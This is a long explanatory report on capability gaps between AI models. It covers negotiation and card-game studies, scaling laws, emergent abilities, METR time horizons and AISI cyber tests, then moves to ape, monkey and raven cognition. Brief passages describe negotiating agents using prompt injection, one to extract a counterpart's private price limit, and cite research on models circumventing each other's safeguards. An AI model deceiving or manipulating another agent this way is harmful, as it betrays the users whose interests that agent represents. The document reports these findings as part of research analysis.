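In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an earlier account of the competition, the researchers used a language model to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for "dominance", meaning an assertive manner. More assertive agents claimed more value in the deals they reached, but the researchers found no significant effect on other outcomes. Some entrants also used tactics that depend on the opponent being an AI, such as prompt injection, which inserts text that the other model may treat as an instruction. MIT Sloan describes such tactics as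 potentially very effective.

The finding that prompts matter can be reconciled with Anthropic's. With 180,000 negotiations, researchers can detect effects far too small to show up among 69 people. The competition's entrants were also trying to win, while Anthropic's employees were answering a few questions about their old belongings. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Since the entrants competed through prompts, the MIT tournament is mainly evidence about strategy and doesn't show how much a more capable model would have gained.

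### Strategic games that widen or narrow the gap

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) compares language models using a program that invents two-player card games with betting. The games resemble poker but add features such as auctions, card swaps and chances to look at an opponent's hand. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 games. Every match was a single deal, and each pair of models played the same deal from both seats so that neither benefited from better cards.

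The researchers gave each model a strength in chips per game. The difference between two models' strengths predicts the margin between them, which is twice the number of chips one wins from the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, and Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, came last with −2.56. The predicted margin between them is about 3.3 chips, so Astra wins around 1.6 chips from Llama in an average game.

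The gap depended strongly on the game. The researchers used simulations to estimate how much the best move at each point depended on what would happen later in the deal, then split the games into thirds by that estimate.

| Games | Gap between the strongest and weakest model |
|---|---|
| Third where later play matters least | 1.8 chips |
| Middle third | 3.0 chips |
| Third where later play matters most | 5.0 chips |

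On the eight hardest games, the gap was 5.6 chips. Some of this widening arises because Shadarevian and colleagues chose those games using a measure of difficulty fitted to the models' own results. When they chose eight games only by how much later play mattered, the gap was still 5.2. Higher stakes also explain part of the widening. After adjusting for payoff size, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap, down from 1.7 times.

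Differences between models are smaller in simple games because several models play them almost perfectly. The researchers calculated optimal strategies for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. Five leading models broke even, the best result anyone can expect against an optimal strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. A better model gains little once its rivals make hardly any mistakes, as with top chess programs starting from a balanced position.

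Mistakes also accumulate over a series of decisions. On the easiest third of the games, the leading models chose a move as good as any available 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the weakest models. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%, although the researchers could score only two of those games. If mistakes were independent, a leading model would get through ten decisions without one 82% of the time in the easy games and 48% in the hard ones, compared with 31% and 2% for the weakest models. As in the multi-step tasks that Gundlach and colleagues considered, the gap widens gradually as the number of steps grows.

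The gap shrank in games where the best move depended more on who the opponent was. The leading models' advantage came from planning ahead, and reasoning about the opponent didn't yet raise their scores. That may be because a player learns so little about its opponent from a single deal. Players in these matches had no memory of earlier deals, so they couldn't learn an opponent's habits the way people learned KataGo's.

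Shadarevian and colleagues directly tested how much it helps to know an opponent's strategy. They had models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, used these as fixed opponents, and told some players exactly what the opponent would do. Players who knew the strategy gained about 0.7 chips per game on average. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87 and Llama 3.3 gained 0.45, but the uncertainty was too large to show that stronger models benefited more.

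The contrast was sharper in five games where the researchers could calculate the best possible reply. They scored each model from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. With the opponent's strategy disclosed, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 (a score slightly above 1 is sampling error) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to 1.01. Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 with or without the disclosure. These results suggest that a player needs some minimum of skill before information about an opponent is useful, but the evidence is limited to one weak model and five games.

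Skill at these games carried over to bargaining. The researchers used the same system to build six other kinds of games, including a market and a negotiation, and the ranking of ten models was similar in each. Strength at the card games predicted results in the new games better than scores on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, did. Results from other strategic contests can therefore be more useful than a general measure of capability for predicting who wins a strategic contest.

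### Whether gains follow the size of the capability gap

Project Deal compared only two models, so its results give one point on the curve relating the gap in capability to the stronger model's advantage. One point fits a straight line, a steep slope or a jump equally well. Finding the curve's shape takes results from several gaps and a measure of capability that doesn't come from the contests themselves.

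Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that a Yale University study used five leading models and examined which of them comes out ahead and why, but Yale's announcement named neither the models nor the winner. Five models make ten pairings, enough to show at least roughly how gains vary with the gap in capability. If all five are close to the frontier, though, the results would cover only small gaps.

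The card games provide many gaps in strength between models, but each model's strength is a summary of its results, as an Elo rating is. The ratings can show whether those results are consistent with one another, and mostly they are. The higher-ranked model did better on average in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and the six exceptions could all be due to chance. Against the fixed opponents whose strategies the players knew, each extra chip of rated strength added about 1.1 chips to the margin (plausible range 0.76 to 1.41). This is consistent with gains in proportion to the gap in rated strength, but it doesn't show how strength rises with an outside measure of capability.

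The ranking comes closest to a jump at the bottom. Eleven of the twelve models are within 1.3 chips of each other, and Llama 3.3 is another 2 chips below the eleventh. Its results also varied by far the most between similar games. Perhaps it falls below the minimum level needed to play these games at all, like the weakest models in the three-part curve of skill that Engels and colleagues proposed. But it may just be much less capable than the others, in which case a smooth curve would produce the same result. Testing models of intermediate strength would help distinguish the two explanations.

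The top models differed little in score. GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.08 chips more than GPT-5.4, which had played in the spring, and Claude Fable 5.1 tied with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer models faced fewer opponents, so their scores are less certain. Still, large improvements in general ability seem to have raised scores little here, probably in part because the older models were already close to perfect play in many of the games.

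Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models could get around each other's safeguards in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They found that success followed an S-curve in the capability gap between the two models. The curve is steep in the middle but smooth, like the one produced by Elo's formula.

### Refusal, force and lasting stakes

Agents in Anthropic's markets could refuse every offer without being punished and keep their owners' belongings and money, so the worst that could happen to them was a series of poor deals. This protection disappears if the stronger side can take what it wants, because the weaker side can then hold out only for as much as its opponent would lose in a fight. The card games had the opposite limitation, since players could win chips from each other but couldn't refuse to play or propose a settlement.

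A stronger agent might also use deception to get around a refusal. 凤凰网 mentions that in one negotiation in Vaccaro's research, an agent tried to make the other reveal private information through prompt injection. In the lamp example, a seller's agent that learned the buyer's limit of $25 could demand $24.99 and keep almost all of the $10 gain. The leak would then matter more than the price difference between Opus and Haiku. The buyer could still refuse on principle, but an agent that only compares the price with its limit would accept. Anthropic didn't make its market especially adversarial, and it expects such attacks to be a greater concern when companies' agents trade for real money.

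The stakes in all these trials also ended with the trial. Employees kept their jobs whatever their agents did, and the card players started every deal with new chips. If chips carried over, a player who started with ten and lost 1.6 per game would run out after about six games. The tournament reset the players' chips thousands of times, so a weak model could lose for months and still be able to play.

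The gaps in capability between these models were narrow compared with those between species. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same model family, and both could understand an offer and reply with another. Even Llama 3.3 could follow the rules of an unfamiliar card game well enough to play it. Chimpanzees can't understand a contract for the forest they live in, and loggers don't need their agreement to cut it down.

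## Whether AI capability itself grows smoothly or in jumps

AI developers can predict quite accurately how much better a model will get at guessing the next word of a text if they spend more on training it. They are much worse at predicting when it will be able to do a particular task, and some abilities have seemed to arrive suddenly. Part of this suddenness comes from how researchers score tasks, and part from tasks that require getting many steps right in a row. A few sharp changes still lack a good explanation.

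### Prediction loss and scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the model's loss with the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens.

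overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a much newer OpenAI model. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and one that gave 47% would have a loss of 0.76. The difference multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher.

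In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and some of their curves held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used for their "meek" developer, each tenfold increase in computing closes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum. OpenAI used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs.

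However, predicting a model's loss isn't the same as predicting what it can do, because loss averages over everything in the test text. Loss can fall whether the model has become better at punctuation or at algebra.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases of apparently sudden progress. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply once the model had 13 billion parameters.

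Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose the answer has five digits and a model's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others. With 50% accuracy per digit, the model gets 3% of answers right. With 80% it gets 33%, and with 95% it gets 77%. So accuracy per digit could rise steadily while the score stayed near zero and then shot up.

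When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of requiring an exact answer, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that some scores of zero came from tests with too few problems. A model that solves one problem in 500 will score zero on a test of 100 problems about 82% of the time. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

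This explains most of the original cases well. Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss on some of the tasks was improving while scores were still near zero. But if one measure rises smoothly, it doesn't follow that every reasonable measure does. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The pattern remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones.

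### Sudden learning and luck in training

Two models of the same size can also turn out differently because training starts from random numbers. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models on tasks that require handling longer inputs than any in the training data, changing only the random starting point. Performance improved steadily with size in some series of models and jumped in others. On these tasks, a model tended either to learn the general rule or to miss it, and larger models were more likely to learn it.

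Suppose a model scores 95% if it learns the rule and 10% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the chance of learning it is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The average score over many training runs would rise with size from 27% to 53% to 78%. A company that could afford only one run at each size would see only scores of 10% or 95%. Any jump in its results would be real, since a model that learned the rule is much more capable than one that didn't, but the size at which it happened would depend partly on luck.

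Abrupt changes also happen within a single training run. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that language models form "induction heads" early in training. These are small mechanisms that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. As they form, the model quickly gets better at using the earlier part of a text, and the loss curve shows a bump. Strict scoring can't be the cause here, because loss gives partial credit. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied a similar process in small networks that learn to attend to a few relevant inputs. The skill appeared suddenly, but its timing depended predictably on the structure of the task.

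Sometimes a gradual change inside a model precedes a sudden jump in its performance. In "grokking", a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then quickly learns to solve them. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed such a network and found that the mechanism for the general solution began forming well before the test scores improved.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested that a network learns a very large number of separate skills, starting with those it uses most often. Each skill might arrive abruptly, but if thousands of them arrive at different times, the average loss falls along a smooth curve. If this is right, a smooth scaling law is no evidence that any particular ability will grow smoothly.

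### Long tasks and all-or-nothing contests

Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, as they did in the card games that language models played. The table is based on the assumptions that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task.

| Success at each step | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
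| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising an agent's reliability per step from 95% to 99.9% would hardly show on a graph, yet it can take the agent from almost certain failure to probable success on a long task. The change is steep but smooth. To go from a 10% chance of finishing to a 90% chance, the agent has to make mistakes about 22 times less often. That factor is about the same for almost any long task, whether it has a hundred steps or ten thousand, although longer tasks require a more reliable agent.

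If an agent can notice a mistake and try again, its chance of finishing a long task rises much more steeply as it becomes more reliable. If it gets three independent attempts at each of 100 steps, raising the success rate of each attempt from 72% to 90% raises its chance of finishing from 11% to 90%, though failed attempts become only 2.8 times rarer. The ability to recover from errors could therefore make progress look sudden even if the agent's basic skills were improving slowly.

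Schaeffer and colleagues treated all-or-nothing scoring as a distortion, which it is if the aim is to measure how much a model has learned. But some real contests are also all-or-nothing. A burglar who knows five of the six digits of a safe's combination can't open it with those alone. A plan to seize power that fails at the last step may leave the plotters worse off than if they had never tried. In such contests, partial progress is worth little to the contestant, though it may be a useful warning to everyone else. In bargaining, by contrast, an agent that haggles slightly better gets a slightly better price.

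The weaker side can sometimes make a contest longer, for example by adding checks that an attacker has to get past. Doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 cuts the overall chance of success from 37% to 13% for an attacker who gets through each step 99% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the chance falls only from 90% to 82%, so this defence works best against attackers who were already likely to fail.

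### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only a few minutes to do a two-hour task. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have results that a computer can check.

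Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 reaching about 110 minutes. They thought the main causes were greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and improved reasoning and tool use. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about a later update, puts the recent doubling time at around three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

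Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists early 2026 time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If each minute of human work counts as one step, o3 made a fatal mistake on about 0.6% of steps and Opus 4.6 on about 0.1%. The strongest later models exceeded what the test could measure, and in May METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

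METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

The trend in AI capability shows no jump, although measuring capability by how long tasks take people can make steady improvement look like one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so a model that improves steadily will progress quickly through that range. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks is much easier than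 going from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low.

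Time horizons are also shorter on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap shows that a 12-hour horizon shouldn't be read as 12 hours of any kind of work. It doesn't show that the trend is false, because real work is messier than a test with a clear answer.

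METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent mistakes can't explain this pattern, because if every attempt were like a coin toss, all six would succeed on only one task in 64. Whether a model completes a task near its horizon therefore depends largely on which task it is. The average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly even though the rate on a single task can go from almost zero to almost 100%.

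### The acceleration in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the 13 released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

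This is a change of slope, and it doesn't contradict the scaling laws, because they relate loss to computing power and OpenAI's graph shows loss over time. If a company suddenly trains much larger models or finds better methods, loss can fall faster over time without any break in its relation to computing power. Raschka would like the same graph with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these possibilities. If OpenAI had kept the same methods and raised its computing power by the same factor each year, the scaling law would have predicted a gradual slowdown.

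gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, a steadier process would have produced similar progress without the kink. Loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.76 over a little less than four years, an average of around 0.06 a year. That is much closer to the old pace than to the new one. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it, which seems reasonable.

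Part of the kink could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the sample of code was small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, describes a hypothesis from METR that could explain the difference. Models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which a measure of single predictions wouldn't capture.

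Pretraining loss also misses much of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic, says loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect this later stage. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that if their loss stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models would improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models actually have, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

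New training methods have changed the pace of AI progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time that reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on programming puzzles with few attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, its acceleration needn't mean that AI is speeding up AI research. The timing may matter more to a rival than the cause, though, because a company that finds a better method a year early can build a large lead in that year.

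Nobody knows how to translate loss into particular abilities. OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 and that it expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 pace and nearly three years at the earlier pace. But Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The two loss figures also don't show whether the mathematical results came from crossing a critical level of ability or from a gradual rise in the chance of finishing a long proof.

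### Two sharp results from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests players in small, unfamiliar game-like environments. They get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

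The difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the setup, because the model was the same. So a model's measured capability can rise by 30 points without any further training. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is harder to interpret. It took eight months and several generations of models, and two scores aren't enough to tell whether capability rose smoothly or jumped in between. It's also hard to tell from scores under 1% how close the March models were to succeeding. The scoring compares a player's efficiency with that of people, so a model that was starting to understand the games but wasted many moves would still have scored badly. Even so, a change in scoring is unlikely to account for most of the rise, since solving nearly every environment is a large improvement by almost any standard.

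The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both compromised its hardest network in every run that finished. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. The network had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Success against a defended network would be less certain, and the comparison is fair only if the older model had the same starting access.

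Scores for partial progress can show how much performance changed in such a jump, and AISI published them for an earlier 32-step network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

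The change from no completions to three looks much less abrupt alongside the rise in average steps completed from 16 to 22. Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies about 95.3% reliability per step and two completions in ten attempts, while an average of 22 implies 97.6% and between four and five completions. The actual results were zero and three. With so few attempts, luck could explain the shortfall, but some of the later steps may also have been harder than the rest. Either way, someone tracking the average would have anticipated the first completion.

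The result on the hardest network doesn't fit this arithmetic as easily. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the same models on other security tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. On a separate set of tests, average success rose from 27% to 59%. If independent mistakes were the only obstacle, that rise would mean fatal mistakes had become about 2.5 times rarer. The newer model compromises the hardest network 90% of the time, so by the same ratio the older one should have succeeded 77% of the time, but it never succeeded.

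The most likely reason is that a network is a single task, while Irregular's figures are averages over many. GPT-5's results in METR's tests suggest that models often go from never completing a particular task to always completing it. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked one skill that the network required, which would have made its other abilities useless there. It may also have been worse at recovering from mistakes, which can cause a very steep change. The average number of steps each model completed would help to tell these explanations apart. A missing skill would be more likely if the older model always stopped at the same place, and unreliability would be more likely if it stopped at many different places.

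On this evidence, strict scoring explains most of the jumps that started the dispute in 2022, and the need to complete many steps in a row can explain the first completions of AISI's 32-step network. Neither is a good explanation for induction heads, for the tasks that GPT-5 always or never completed, or for the reversal on the hardest network. It is still unclear whether the rise on ARC-AGI-3 and the start of groundbreaking mathematics were smooth or sudden, because there are too few measurements between the failures and the successes. A developer watching averages could therefore see steady progress and still be surprised by a jump on the one task that decides a contest.

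## Tests comparing apes, children and other animals

Psychologists have given nearly the same set of tests to chimpanzees, toddlers, monkeys, lemurs and ravens. The species differ much less in their scores than in their power over the world, and chimpanzees beat the children on a few tests. The scores are this close partly because the tests leave out abilities in which humans have a large lead, such as learning quickly. But individual ability doesn't seem to explain all of humans' power.

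### Difference of degree or of kind

In 1871 Charles Darwin wrote that the minds of humans and other animals differ in degree and not in kind. He still called the difference "enormous" and said it would remain "immense" even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog over the wolf (quoted in Penn, 2011, *why are we so odd?*). But a difference in kind can matter very little. For example, bees see ultraviolet light and humans don't, but this gives bees no power over humans.

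In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He thought humans were the exception because only they had a built-in capacity for language. If he was right, intelligence is the same from fish to chimpanzees and jumps only with humans.

Macphail's strongest argument was that an animal may fail a test because of how the researchers ran it. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) gives the example of a matching test. An animal sees a shape and gets food for choosing the matching one of two others. Researchers then switch to new shapes to find out whether it has learned the idea of matching. Monkeys usually passed and pigeons usually failed. But pigeons did as well as monkeys once they had to peck the first shape 20 times and had trained with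 three shapes instead of two. Two shapes allow only four different displays, which a pigeon can memorise. Three shapes allow twelve, so learning the rule becomes worthwhile.

*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers on Macphail's hypothesis. Nearly all the contributors agreed that animals don't differ in kind, but most thought they differ in degree, for example in how fast they learn. Some also doubted that language sets humans apart, because it combines several abilities that other animals have to some extent.

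Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that there is a break between humans and all other living animals. They accept that other animals learn about relations they can perceive, but argue that only humans can see that two relations are alike when the things involved look different. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

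Many animals pass a test that seems to require this ability. The animal sees a sample pair of objects. If they are identical, it has to choose another identical pair over a mixed pair, and if they are different, it has to choose the mixed pair. Penn and colleagues think an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks. Their best evidence is an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the sample had only two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still passed when the two icons were the same but did no better than chance when they were different.

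We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety. In information theory, the variety of *n* different icons is log₂ *n* bits, so sixteen different icons have 4 bits and two have only 1. Identical icons have 0 bits however many there are. Judged by variety, two different icons are therefore much harder to tell from two identical ones than sixteen different icons are from sixteen identical ones. A baboon that understood "different" the way people do should have found two icons no harder than sixteen.

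But the experiment was tiny, and some apes have done better than the baboons. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed a test with only two items and no training in symbols. Penn and colleagues reply that these apes could also have compared variety. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a sceptic can attribute almost any success to a simpler method. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thinks Penn and colleagues may have dismissed animals' abilities too quickly, although they rely partly on his pigeon experiments.

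In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) point out that chimpanzees do better at comparing relations after learning tokens that stand for "same" and "different". Children under about four also tend to need words for the relations. If a plastic token is enough to let a chimpanzee compare relations, the gap between chimpanzees and humans may be narrower than Penn and colleagues think. Penn and colleagues could answer that the token turns the problem into an easier one.

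They agree with Darwin that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so their claim concerns only the species alive today. Suddendorf (2008) argues that the difference looks like a break because every closely related hominid has died out. If only the tallest and shortest members of a family were alive, nobody could tell from them whether the family had ever included people of medium height.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

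Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans are simply more intelligent in general or have special skills for learning from others and communicating with them. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and lived in African sanctuaries, while the orangutans averaged six and lived at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on every kind of task.

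Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six concerned other individuals. Each animal or child completed all sixteen in three to five hours spread over several days. In most tasks the subject had to find a hidden reward by pointing at one of two or three places.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where rewards are | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Tracking a reward through hidden moves | 79% | 64% | 60% |
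| Tracking it when the tray turns | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| Tracking it when cups change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Choosing the larger amount | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Choosing the larger amount after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward from a rattling noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Finding a reward from the bump it makes | 83% | 68% | 64% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
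| Choosing the tool that will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding a person's cues | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Pointing to show where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Taking account of where a person is looking | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Working out what a person is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, and the orangutans averaged 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special social skills, which children then use to learn the other skills and knowledge of their culture.

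Both averages combine tasks with very different results. The children led on three of the four tasks about physical causes, with an average of 80% against the chimpanzees' 63%. The chimpanzees caught up because they were much better at using a stick, a task that consisted of a single trial. On the social tasks, copying a demonstrated solution accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The children therefore had one very large advantage, in copying, and several moderate ones across both physical and social tasks.

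Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes of any kind, including the thoughts that cause other people's behaviour. That would fit the children's results with rattles and bumps, and it resembles the break that Penn and colleagues describe.

### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens

If intelligence were a single ladder with humans at the top, monkeys should score below apes on these tests, and lemurs below monkeys. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 macaques and five baboons. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) tested three species of lemur, including the mouse lemur, which has one of the smallest brains of any primate. The next table shows average scores on the six groups of tasks. The animals' brain volumes come from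 Fichtel and colleagues. The human volume is the average for living people given earlier, not a figure for toddlers.

| Species | Brain (ml) | Space | Quantities | Causes and tools | Copying | Communication | Gaze and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human children | 1,330 | 71% | 67% | 65% | 86% | 72% | 65% |
| Chimpanzees | 368 | 71% | 68% | 66% | 10% | 57% | 40% |
| Orangutans | 377 | 60% | 63% | 55% | 7% | 55% | 36% |
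| Baboons | 167 | 69% | 66% | 46% | 7% | 69% | 57% |
| Macaques | 64 | 54% | 67% | 46% | 0% | 53% | 59% |
| Mouse lemurs | 1.6 | 51% | 64% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 44% |

The ranking of the species varies by column. The macaques did significantly better than the chimpanzees on gaze and intentions, although Schmitt and colleagues caution that following someone's gaze may be little more than a reflex. The monkeys scored low on causes and tools mainly because none of them used the stick, and the difference from the apes disappeared when the researchers left that task out. Lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks overall but about as well on the social ones. Fichtel and colleagues excluded copying and stick use from that comparison because almost no lemur managed either.

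Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tests for eight hand-raised ravens, leaving out the stick task. By four months old, the birds had all the skills the researchers tested for. They performed much like adult apes on quantities, causes and all three groups of social tasks, but not on space.

Even chimpanzees and bonobos, which are very closely related, have different strengths. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees did better on tasks about tools and causes, while bonobos did better on tasks about gaze and intentions. The two did about equally well on everything else. The difference on tool tasks matches their behavior in the wild, where chimpanzees use many tools and bonobos use very few.

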